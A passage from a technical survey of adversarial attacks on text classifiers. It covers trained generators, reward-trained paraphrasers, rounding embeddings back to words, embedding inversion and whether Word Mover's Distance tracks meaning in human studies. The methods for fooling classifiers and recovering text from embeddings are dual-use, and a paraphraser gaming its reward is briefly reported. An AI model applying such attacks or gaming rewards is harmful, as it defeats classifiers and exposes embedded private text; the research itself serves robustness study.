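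DILMA also lacks the main advantage of a model attack. In *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier version that restarts its updates from the pretrained weights for each text. In effect, DILMA is an optimisation attack that searches over a language model's weights instead of words.

### Other ways to stay close to the original

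Three other designs do train a generator once and reuse it. None uses WMD, but their results suggest what a WMD term could and could not do.

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a conditional autoencoder in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*. An encoder compresses the text into a vector, and a decoder writes a text from that vector and a chosen label. The loss rewards the decoder for reproducing the original and for making the classifier choose a wrong label. Each label also has a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real texts with that label from generated ones, and the decoder is trained to produce texts that the discriminator classifies as real.

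The discriminators were essential for keeping the intended sentiment. In one test, the decoder wrote film reviews from random vectors, and the researchers checked by hand whether each review had the intended sentiment. Of the short reviews, 75% did with discriminators and 15% did without them, although the attack fooled the classifier slightly more often without them (94.1% instead of 90.2%). Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make the classifier call a positive review negative is to insert words like "bad". Training the decoder to reproduce its input did not prevent this. WMD might not either, because changing one word in a long review adds little to the distance. WMD also cannot be computed for reviews written from random vectors, because there is no original to compare them with.

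Xu and colleagues also trained an autoencoder to reproduce its input, and added a term for the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the two texts. (The printed loss adds the similarity, which would push the texts apart, so a minus sign is probably missing.) This term did not preserve sentiment in an early version of the attack. Two annotators judged a small sample of its output and agreed that only 12% had kept the original sentiment. They could not judge the sentiment of another 80%.

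Other changes helped more. Agreement rose to 46% when Xu and colleagues stopped training the generator to aim for near-certainty in the wrong label, then to 64% with counter-fitted embeddings, which separate antonyms, and to 68% with a copy mask. The mask ranks words by how much weight one of the target classifiers gives them. The generator can rewrite only the top-ranked words and copies the rest.

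The mask also limits WMD. If the generator may rewrite $N$ of $n$ words and no two words in the vocabulary are more than $D$ apart, identity matching gives

$$\text{WMD} \;\le\; \frac{N}{n}\,D.$$

This holds for every output, however badly the generator performs. But the rewritten words are the ones most likely to carry the sentiment, so a small WMD is weak evidence that the sentiment survived.

### Training with rewards

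Reinforcement learning avoids the need for gradients through word choice. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, introduced a paraphrasing model trained this way in 2022, and Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, give a full account. The model writes a paraphrase, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write paraphrases that earn more than usual for that original. The reward is

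$$r(x, x') = \max\big(0, \min(\alpha, \; \eta\,\delta(x,x')\,[f(x)_y - f(x')_y])\big),$$

where the square brackets contain the drop in the correct label's probability, $\eta$ scales it and $\alpha$ caps it. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 if it fails any.

Three checks use other models to test for contradiction, similarity and acceptable grammar. A separate penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the original paraphraser. The penalty limits drift in the model's writing style but does not measure the distance between two texts.

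The reward depends only on the finished text, so an attacker could add a limit on exact WMD to $\delta$, or subtract the distance from the reward, without needing smoothing or average embeddings. This is probably the simplest way to try what Gong and colleagues suggested.

Training on this reward raised the attack's success rate on film reviews from 14.5% to 85.5%. The model wrote 48 paraphrases of each sentence, and the attack succeeded if at least one fooled the classifier and passed the checks. Under the same checks, TextFooler succeeded 67.7% of the time with a similar number of queries. A much slower search reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries on average.

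These results come from the best of three training runs, chosen on separate validation data, and the runs varied widely. In a small test on financial news, people gave the altered text its original label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the strongest competing attack and 100% for the paraphraser before training.

During training, the model found many ways to exploit the reward, such as changing capital letters, shuffling phrases, repeating "and" and inserting phone numbers. Roth and colleagues added two more checks to stop it from writing very short sentences and tacking on words like "nonetheless". WMD would miss several of the other tricks. Shuffling phrases does not change it, nor does repeating "and" if stop words are removed first, and a phone number without an embedding is dropped.

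*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) describes a later paraphraser whose reward depends on whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. This could catch an inserted "not" that barely changes WMD, if the model used to test implication is accurate on that pair.

### What training saves and what it gives up

Ren and colleagues trained their generator for about an hour on short film reviews and three hours on IMDB. The trained generator took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for the sign method with nearest-neighbour rounding. It would make up an hour of training time after about 5,200 texts compared with the sign method, but only after 100,000 compared with TextBugger. Xu and colleagues report 0.03 seconds for their generator and 1 second for TextFooler. An attacker with a few hundred texts has little reason to train a generator,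 but it may be worthwhile for someone producing examples to retrain a classifier.

The savings also depend on attacking the same classifier each time. One of Baluja and Fischer's networks succeeded 82.5% of the time against the digit classifier it was trained on, but between 7.7% and 28.9% against four others. One of the four had the same architecture and differed only in its starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on unseen classifiers, though it remained lower than on the three used in training.

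An attacker who uses a generator also loses control over individual texts. An optimisation attack can adjust the weight on distance for each text, lowering it only when a higher weight fails. A generator is trained with one $\beta$ for all texts, and its training loss limits only the average distance. If the average WMD on the training texts is 0.1, at most a fifth of them can have a WMD of 0.5 or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.1. But some of those texts could be terrible, and the average may be different on new texts.

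An attacker can restore a limit by checking each output and discarding those too far from the original, as Baluja and Fischer propose for images used in retraining. With a generator that writes 48 candidates, the attacker could also keep the successful one with the lowest WMD. At the speed Backurs and colleagues measured for Amazon reviews, computing 48 exact distances would take about 0.02 seconds. Discarding outputs may leave some originals with no acceptable version, and for those the attacker has to generate more candidates or go back to searching one text at a time.

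## Turning perturbed embeddings back into words, and what it costs

Trained generators write words directly, but an attack that moves embeddings has to round the resulting vector at each position to a real word. Rounding can undo much of the attack, as the IMDB results showed. It also takes time, and Gong and colleagues identified the nearest-neighbour search as the bottleneck of their method.

### Counting the work

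To round a perturbed vector $z$, the program compares it with the embedding $e_w$ of every word $w$ in the vocabulary. The squared distance is

$$\|z - e_w\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z \cdot e_w + \|e_w\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every word, and the program can compute the last in advance. The nearest word is therefore the one with the largest value of $z \cdot e_w - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_w\|^2$. Computing this value for each word takes one multiplication per dimension.

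Gong and colleagues cut or padded each IMDB review to 400 words and searched 2.2 million GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions. Exact rounding then takes about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications per review. The vectors fill 2.6 GB of memory at four bytes per number.

Exact search would take 26 seconds per review on a processor core that does ten billion multiplications a second, or more than a week for the 25,000 test reviews. Gong and colleagues report 12 combinations of attack and noise level on those reviews, which would take about three months. They call exact search "almost impractical", which is fair for a single core. A graphics processor that does ten trillion multiplications a second would finish one combination in 11 minutes.

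The work shrinks in proportion to both the number of words and the number of dimensions.

| Vocabulary | Words | Dimensions | Multiplications per 400-word text | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of GloVe | 2,200,000 | 300 | 260 billion | 2.6 GB |
| Typical transformer | 30,000 | 768 | 9.2 billion | 92 MB |
| GloVe, cut to a task's words | 20,000 | 300 | 2.4 billion | 24 MB |
| Small embedding trained on the task | 20,000 | 50 | 0.4 billion | 4 MB |

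### A smaller embedding

In their closing paragraph, Gong and colleagues proposed speeding up rounding with a smaller embedding trained on the specific task. With 20,000 words and 50 dimensions, it would need 660 times fewer multiplications than GloVe. But most of that saving requires no training. Keeping only 20,000 of the GloVe vectors reduces the work by a factor of 110, and going from 300 dimensions to 50 adds only a factor of 6.

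The proposal also matters less for newer classifiers. An attack on a transformer usually perturbs the transformer's own embeddings, and turning these back into words with a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments takes about 29 times fewer multiplications than with GloVe.

A smaller vocabulary can make the texts worse. In the same paper, Gong and colleagues say their method relies heavily on the size and quality of the embedding and that more alternatives for each word would improve the results. A vocabulary drawn from the training texts contains only the synonyms that occur there, and Reuters-2 had 3,300 training stories. A smaller vocabulary also leaves wider gaps between words, so the attack needs more noise to change a word, and the replacements are likely to be farther from the originals.

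Training on the task also changes which words are close together. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", but separating "dull" from "ugly" helps it little, since both suggest a negative review. Its embedding might have kept "4/10" away from "7/10", which would have helped. It might also put "dull" next to "ugly", and swapping them would then add little to a WMD computed with the same vectors. An attacker could avoid this second problem by rounding with the small embedding and measuring WMD with a general one.

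### Approximate search with Annoy

Gong and colleagues used Annoy, a Spotify library that searches faster but may miss the nearest vector. Annoy first builds a tree by picking two vectors at random, splitting the collection along the plane halfway between them, and splitting each part the same way until the groups are small. With about 100 vectors per group, 2.2 million vectors need roughly 15 levels of splits.

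To look up a vector, Annoy follows a tree down to one group, checking at each split which side of the plane the vector is on. The true nearest neighbour may lie just across a plane, in another group, so Annoy builds many trees with different random splits and also explores branches across planes close to the vector. It then computes the distance to every vector it has collected and returns the closest. With 50 trees and 5,000 collected vectors, for example, a lookup takes about 1.7 million multiplications instead of 660 million.

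A miss does the most needless harm when Annoy overlooks the original word, because the attack then replaces a word that exact rounding would have kept. This raises the change rate and WMD. The program can prevent it by always checking the original word too, which takes 300 multiplications. If Annoy misses some other word, it returns one farther from the perturbed vector, which may read worse or fail to fool the classifier. A miss can't produce a false success, because the attack runs the classifier on the finished text.

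Gong and colleagues don't report how often Annoy missed the nearest word, so "TahitiNut" may not have been the nearest word to the perturbed vector for "cliché".

### Listing the candidates in advance

An attack can avoid nearly all of this searching by storing each word's nearest neighbours, such as the closest 15. Finding the neighbours of 20,000 words by exact search through GloVe takes as much computation as rounding 50 texts of 400 words by full search. After that, the program compares each perturbed vector only with the original word and its 15 neighbours, which takes about 1.9 million multiplications per text instead of 260 billion.

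Candidate sets also change which words the attack can return. At its strongest setting, the sign method moved each word 6.9 units, and the nearest word to such a vector may be far outside the original word's 15 neighbours. Full rounding would return that word, whereas a candidate set allows only the original or one of its neighbours. The attack may succeed less often, but it should produce fewer replacements like "TahitiNut". It could still turn "4/10" into "7/10" if they are neighbours. An attacker who wants to exclude antonyms can delete them from the candidate sets once, before attacking any text.

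### Rounding during the search

An attack that rounds its vectors to real words only at the end can't adjust for the changes rounding makes. Seq2Sick, the attack on translation and summarisation models, rounds every vector after each step, which undoes small steps. Suppose the nearest other word is 4 units away and each step moves the vector by 0.5. The fifth step would take the vector past the halfway point, but if rounding returns it to the original word after every step, it never gets more than 0.5 away.

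Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, avoid this by rounding the vectors to a text after each step but continuing the search from the unrounded vectors. The attack can then test a real text at every step while small movements still add up. However, 100 exact rounding passes over the full GloVe vocabulary would take $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications per text, so frequent rounding is practical mainly with a small vocabulary or candidate sets.

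Experiments on a related problem suggest that frequent rounding can save time overall. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes attempts to recover prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, the vectors the model computes at each position. Optimising one word vector at a time and rounding it at the end took 17.8 or 30.6 seconds per token, depending on the settings. SipIt, a method from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), rounds at every step and rules out tokens it has already tried. On the same 100 prompts, it took 0.65 seconds per token and recovered every prompt exactly. It is faster because it stops as soon as a real token reproduces the hidden state. An adversarial attack can likewise stop as soon as a real text fools the classifier.

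Trying more than the nearest word also helps. Słowikowski and Majewski tested up to 2,000 of the nearest tokens at each position and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Recovery rose to about 84% with twice as many optimisation steps, and to 97.5% with both the extra steps and up to 10,000 tokens, though the samples differed. Most failures were common function words, which lie in crowded parts of the embedding space. An attacker could similarly try several nearby words at each position, but every extra text would need another run of the classifier.

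GBDA and *TextGrad* (2022) both sample from their word weights instead of rounding, and *TextGrad* also optimises which positions to change. Sampling can find texts that rounding would miss. If ten positions each give one word a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, rounding always produces the same text, which has only a 0.6% chance of being drawn at random. Sampling 100 texts tries many other combinations, some of which may fool the classifier when the rounded text does not.

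### Moving only towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restrict the perturbation itself. For a word with embedding $u$, let $d_k$ be the vector of length one that points from $u$ to another word's embedding $e_k$. The perturbation must be a combination of these directions:

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k, \qquad d_k = \frac{e_k - u}{\|e_k - u\|}.$$

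If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$, the loss changes at a rate of $g \cdot d_k$ as the word moves towards $e_k$. The method sets each $\alpha_k$ in proportion to this rate. To produce a text, it replaces the most perturbed word with the one whose $\alpha_k$ is largest, so it needs no further search.

Computing the directions between all pairs of words would take on the order of $|V|^2$ operations for a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, so Sato and colleagues use only the ten nearest neighbours of each word. This also makes the restriction meaningful. Their embeddings for film reviews have 256 dimensions, and directions to a few hundred words are normally enough to build any vector in such a space, so with the whole vocabulary available the perturbation could point anywhere.

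The perturbations were mainly meant for training better classifiers, and restricting them did not make the classifiers worse. Training on perturbed IMDB reviews reduced the error rate from 7.05% to 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and to 6.08% with restricted ones. The restricted perturbations were also much easier to interpret. Unrestricted ones pointed from "practise" towards "UNFORTUNETELY", and from the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze". These embeddings were trained on the film reviews themselves, so using a small embedding trained on the task's own texts doesn't guarantee sensible replacements.

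One restricted perturbation produced a good adversarial text by changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie", which switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. But in another review, the strongest direction led from "better" to "worse", which could change the correct label. Sato and colleagues print four adversarial texts and don't give a success rate, so we can't tell how often the method finds a harmless replacement.

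Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, point out that a combination of ten directions can also move a word away from some neighbours. Their method lets each word move only towards whichever of its 15 nearest neighbours is best aligned with the unrestricted perturbation. It also cancels the smallest 75% of the movements, which still leaves about 60 words moving in an average 240-word IMDB review.

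Barham and Feizi compared the reviews' perplexity under a language model, where lower perplexity means more likely text. The original reviews scored 117.9, compared with 119.0 for their method, 122.5 for unrestricted perturbations and 123.9 for the method of Sato and colleagues. Restricting perturbations to directions toward real words therefore gave lower perplexity than leaving them unrestricted only when Barham and Feizi also limited how many words moved.

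They also report that with the best settings for all three methods, most perturbed vectors were still closest to the original word, so rounding to the nearest word would mostly return the original text. An attacker can instead choose the word each vector moved towards, but this assumes that the classifier will respond to the full move as it did to a small part of it. It may not, so the attacker still has to test the real text.

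### Decoding with a language model

Nearest-neighbour rounding treats each position separately, so it can't tell whether the new word fits the sentence. Yuan and colleagues use BERT to take the rest of the sentence into account. Their attack, T-PGD, takes its gradients from a BERT classifier that the attacker trains, and needs only labels from the target model. It starts by masking one random word, which BERT will fill in, and then repeats these steps:

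1. Add the current perturbation to the word embeddings and pass them through some of BERT's layers.
2. Use BERT's masked-word predictor to choose a word at each position.
3. Measure the new text's similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Query the target if the text is new and more similar than any earlier one.
4. Stop if the target gives a wrong label, the similarity is above a threshold and the text contains no antonyms of the original words. Otherwise, take another gradient step from the current vectors.

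The masked-word prediction layer scores each word $w$ as $h \cdot a_w + b_w$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $a_w$ and $b_w$ are learned. Nearest-neighbour search has the same form, with $a_w = e_w$ and $b_w = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|e_w\|^2$. With 30,000 words and 768 dimensions, both take about 23 million multiplications per position. Once the attack has run the text through BERT's layers, decoding with a language model therefore takes little more computation than rounding. Its results are better because those layers mix information from the whole sentence into each hidden state.

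A decoder may also rewrite words that the attack didn't need to change. Yuan and colleagues discourage this by adding a term to the loss that rewards decoding the original words. In attacks on BERT using short film reviews, adding this term raised average similarity from 0.79 to 0.92 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 97%.

The decoder accounts for part of the attack's success. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient perturbations with random noise of matching size, the attack still succeeded on 47.5% of the reviews, with a similarity of 0.79. Using the gradient makes the attack much more effective and keeps its texts closer to the originals.

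T-PGD had a 97.3% success rate against XLNet, another language model, changing 14.8% of the words and using 211 queries per review. GBDA had a 56.6% success rate and changed 45.0% of the words. Three human judges gave the correct label to 92% of the original reviews but only 68% of those altered by T-PGD, despite the antonym check. The judges' average rating for grammar and fluency fell from 4.63 to 3.52 out of 5.

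Decoding this way doesn't limit WMD either. The predictor chooses a word that suits the sentence, which may be much farther from the original word than its nearest neighbour. An attack with a WMD limit would have to compute WMD on each decoded text.

### Recovering a sentence from one vector

So far, every position has had its own vector. An attacker could instead represent a whole sentence by one vector, move it slightly and decode the result. This could produce a paraphrase with a different length or word order, but decoding is much harder. Recovering 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes 32 searches through 30,000 options when each position has its own vector, whereas with a single vector there are about $10^{143}$ possible texts of that length.

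*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which turns embeddings back into text. One network first guesses the text from the vector. The program then embeds the guess, and a second network compares the two vectors and revises the text. Repeating the revision brings the guess closer to the target, and keeping several guesses at a time (beam search) helps further.

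In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same system on newer commercial embeddings, but used at most five revisions and no beam search over guesses. The last row of the table gives their result for general instructions, and the original Vec2Text results are above it.

| Embedding model | Text length | Revisions | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | none | 0% |
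| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 | 40.6% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50, with beam search | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 50, with beam search | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 50, with beam search | 8.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | up to 5 | 24.5% |

Vec2Text's accuracy depends heavily on length, so it would rarely recover a 200-word film review exactly. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, perhaps because many follow the same patterns. Near misses can change the meaning. In one of their examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as one about its symptoms and treatment.

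Training takes a lot of computation because each embedding model needs its own pair of networks. Morris and colleagues trained on five million passages for the GTR model, and their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors for text-embedding-3-small. Once trained, their systems took between 25 and 60 minutes to decode 800 texts, or roughly 2 to 4.5 seconds each.

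Later methods need less training. ZSinvert, from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, uses a language model to propose continuations and keeps those whose embeddings are most similar to the target. A correction model, which takes ten minutes to train and works for any embedding, then repairs the wording. Decoding takes 90 seconds per text and gives word-overlap scores of only 50 to 60 out of 100. Without the correction, the decoded text of one email included "yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!". *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other approaches. ALGEN uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a translation from another model's embedding space into the attacker's own, and Zero2Text learns the translation during its search, without leaked examples.

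These methods try to recover an existing text, whereas an attacker would be decoding a vector that has been moved away from any known text. Morris and colleagues tested something similar by adding random noise to GTR embeddings as a defence. With noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the reconstructions' word-sequence overlap with the original fell to 13% of its value without noise. Across 768 dimensions, such noise has a length of about 0.28, compared with 1 for the embedding. An adversarial perturbation isn't random, but one of similar size could well make the wording unpredictable. ZSinvert still works at this noise level, although its reconstructions only loosely match the original wording even without noise.

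Recovering a text is much easier with a language model's hidden states at every position. In models like GPT-2, each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order, checking each guess against the known state. Nikolaou and colleagues used it to recover 20-token GPT-2 prompts with perfect accuracy in an average of 28 seconds, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. Recovering ten tokens took 112 seconds for Mistral 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, and 549 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 128,000. For both models, SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

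Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that different prompts almost surely give different states at the last position. In principle, a single vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, but they leave efficient recovery of the prompt to future work.

SipIt's guarantee for noisy states shows why exact inversion doesn't help much with an attack. SipIt recovers the original prompt as long as the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce there. An attacker who perturbs the states by less than that gets the original text back, just as a word vector moved less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour rounds back to its original word. The proof guarantees that different prompts have different states, but most vectors aren't the state of any prompt, so with more noise there may be no token that matches.

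## Whether a small distance means the same meaning

An attack that ends with real words and a small WMD may still change the text's meaning. A limit on WMD is useful only if texts with a small WMD between them usually mean the same thing. A limited search found no study that compared human judgements of adversarial texts with WMD. The evidence is indirect, coming from WMD's behaviour on ordinary documents and from human ratings of attacks that limit other distances.

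### How much WMD adds to counting words

Kusner and colleagues reported that WMD's classification error was 0.42 times that of plain word counts. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, repeated the test and traced most of this advantage to an uneven comparison. WMD divides each word's count by the length of the text, but Kusner and colleagues used raw counts for the baseline. With raw counts, a long and a short report of the same football match look far apart just because their lengths differ.

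When Sato and colleagues divided the baseline's word counts by text length, as WMD does, WMD's average error was 0.917 times the baseline's, or 0.952 times after they removed duplicate documents from the collections. On the original collections, TF-IDF, a standard method that gives rare words more weight, had a relative error of 0.861, which is lower than plain WMD's, and it takes much less computation. WMD with the same weights had the lowest error, at 0.804, so the embeddings help, but only a little.

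Sato and colleagues also prove that the normalised word-count distance is a special case of WMD. Suppose that leaving a word in place costs 0 and that changing it into any other word costs 2. The cheapest plan leaves as much weight in place as it can, which is $\min(d_i, d'_i)$ for each word $i$, and moves the rest at a cost of 2. The total is

$$2\Big(1 - \sum_i \min(d_i, d'_i)\Big) = \sum_i |d_i - d'_i|.$$

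The two sides are equal because $|a - b| = a + b - 2\min(a,b)$ and each set of weights sums to 1. The right-hand side is the distance between the two lists of word weights. Comparing word counts therefore gives the same result as WMD when the embeddings put all different words equally far apart.

Real embeddings come close to this. Sato and colleagues plotted how far each word travelled in the optimal plan between pairs of similar documents, using 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. The distances peaked sharply at 0, where the same word occurred in both documents, and nearly all the others were around 1. As a result, WMD closely followed the word-count distance. GloVe gave similar results. When they reduced the vectors to five dimensions, the distances spread out and WMD followed the word-count distance less closely, but classification got worse because the vectors had lost too much information.

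A nonsensical text can have a smaller WMD from the original than a reasonable paraphrase does. In one example, "Obama" is 1.174 from "President" and 1.342 from "band". Changing "Obama greets" to "band greets" gives a WMD of 0.67, whereas changing it to "President speaks" gives 1.08 because both words have changed.

For attacks that replace words, a limit on WMD may therefore do little more than limit the change rate, as the examples from Gong and colleagues suggested. With the distances in the example, seven replacements as bad as "band" add the same total distance as eight replacements as good as "President", so the limit gives an attacker little reason to choose better words.

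The resemblance is probably weaker for attacks that choose from a word's nearest neighbours. Their replacements are closer to the original words than matched words in two separate documents typically are to each other, and these distances can vary proportionally more. WMD may then distinguish a good replacement from a mediocre one, but only if a shorter distance reflects a smaller change in meaning.

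### Opposites, word order and negation

Opposites often lie close together in embeddings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the nearest neighbours of "east" in GloVe include "west", "north" and "south", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Changing a text to say the opposite, as one attack did by raising a film's score from "4/10" to "7/10", can therefore produce a smaller WMD than a harmless change of wording.

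WMD also ignores word order, so an attack that minimises it over all possible texts could change "The sequel is better than the original" to "The original is better than the sequel" at a distance of zero.

Inserting "not" also adds little WMD. If all words are about equally far apart, it adds about as much as replacing one word with an unrelated one, so any limit that allows one arbitrary replacement will usually allow it. Removing a negation adds just as little. In an example from Morris and colleagues, who tightened TextFooler's constraints, the original TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT's label switched from negative to positive, but the edit had also removed the criticism.

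### Vectors that separate opposites

Counter-fitting, the method of Mrkšić and colleagues, adjusts existing embeddings using lists of synonyms and antonyms. Let $d(u,w)$ be one minus the cosine similarity of two original vectors, and let $u'$ and $w'$ be the adjusted vectors. The method minimises

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(u',w')\big) + \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(u',w') + \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max\big(0,\, d(u',w') - d(u,w)\big).$$

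The antonym term pushes opposites apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the synonym term pulls synonyms together. The last term keeps words that were already close together, which preserves most of the information in the original embeddings. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, adjusting a vocabulary of 76,427 words took less than two minutes on a laptop.

The adjustment raised the GloVe vectors' rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.41 to 0.58. The best result, from a different set of starting vectors, was 0.74, close to the average correlation of 0.78 between individual annotators and the combined ratings. After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "costly" and "pricey" but no opposites.

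Some neighbours were still poor substitutes, such as "London" and "BBC" for "British", and the method failed to separate "bride" and "groom" properly. It also adjusts each listed pair without accounting for how the two words relate to others. *Attract-Repel*, a successor described in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), does account for other words.

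Counter-fitting helps a filter on individual words more than it helps WMD. Two unit vectors at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, roughly the distance between unrelated words. After counter-fitting, changing "good" to "bad" would therefore add about as much to WMD as changing it to "soundtrack". In a 200-word review, either change adds only 0.007. Reordering the words still adds nothing, and inserting "not" still adds about as much as one replacement.

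Contextual vectors, such as those in BERTScore, help capture word order, and an inserted "not" can change the vectors of the words around it. But a word with a different meaning may fit the same context, which is why BERTScore barely fell when "Tuesday" replaced "Monday".

### The thresholds in TextFooler

None of the human studies that follow measured WMD. They tested attacks that limit the distance between individual words, require whole sentences to stay similar, or do both. TextFooler does both, and several groups have studied it.

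Jin and colleagues describe choosing replacements from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. According to a comment in the source code of the TextAttack library, the released TextFooler program uses 0.5. For vectors of length one, this lower threshold raises the largest allowed distance from 0.77 to 1.

The same comment points out a mistake in the sentence check, which uses the angle between two sentence vectors without dividing it by $\pi$. As a result, a minimum similarity of 0.5 allows angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, instead of 90 degrees. This makes the program stricter about sentences than the paper describes, although it is more lenient about words.

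Jin and colleagues had two judges rate each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). Altered film reviews averaged 0.91. Morris and colleagues got a much less favourable result by asking a different question. They highlighted the differences between the two texts and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack on each dataset, they gathered ten ratings for each of 100 texts. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic algorithm 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree".

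Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. One of their examples changes a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". WMD would have the same problem, because it gives such texts a small distance.

A grammar checker found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. In a separate test with short film reviews, people distinguished real from altered texts 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

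To find stricter thresholds, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of texts at different levels of similarity. They settled on a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the latter measured with a BERT-based sentence encoder, and added the grammar checker. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT. The last column gives the success rate with the limit on word distance removed and the other new constraints kept.

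| Texts | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success, before | Success, after | Success without word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

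The limit on the distance between word embeddings prevented the most attacks. Attack success on Yelp rose only to 22.9% without the sentence check and to 5.8% without the grammar checker. A strict distance limit can therefore block most of TextFooler's attacks, and the remaining adversarial texts are better.

A limit on WMD could allow replacements that a limit on each word's distance would reject. For vectors of length one, a minimum cosine of 0.9 means a distance of at most 0.45. The stricter attack changed 11.1% of the words in short film reviews, so matching each word with its replacement gives an average WMD of at most 0.05. But a 20-word review also has a WMD of at most 0.05 if one word moves by 1, the largest distance that the original TextFooler program allowed. A WMD limit of 0.05 would therefore allow that replacement, even though the word moves by more than 0.45.

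### Whether readers keep the original label

A text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label, so Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked crowd workers separate questions about paraphrase quality, naturalness and sentiment. They first tuned the attacks to similar strengths, because an attack that rarely fools the classifier can easily produce good texts. For each of three attacks and two strengths, they sampled 50 altered Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, half originally positive and half negative.

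TextFooler did best overall and was the only attack that produced reasonable paraphrases. But Xu and colleagues concluded that all three attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the review.

They also ran the attacks of Gong and colleagues, which scored too poorly on automatic measures to be among the three. With the classifier's accuracy at about 73%, texts from the sign method scored 2.7 out of 100 for word overlap with the original, while TextFooler's scored 88.5. On encoder similarity, where identical texts score 100, the sign method's texts scored −33.6 and TextFooler's scored 84.1.

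The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), in which 378 people judged over 3,000 original and altered reviews of films and services, none longer than 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks and covered a wide range of change rates. In the main part of the survey, each participant saw five original and five altered texts, one at a time, and never two versions of the same text.

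Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals but 71.86% of the altered texts. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. When they saw both versions together, they gave the altered text an average of 2.11 out of 4 for keeping the meaning.

The attacks differed a lot, and the table groups them by where their replacement words come from.

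| Attack | Source of replacements | Correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary database | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked-word prediction | 71.1% | 2.07 |
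| PSO | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked-word prediction | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked-word prediction | 55.4% | 1.70 |

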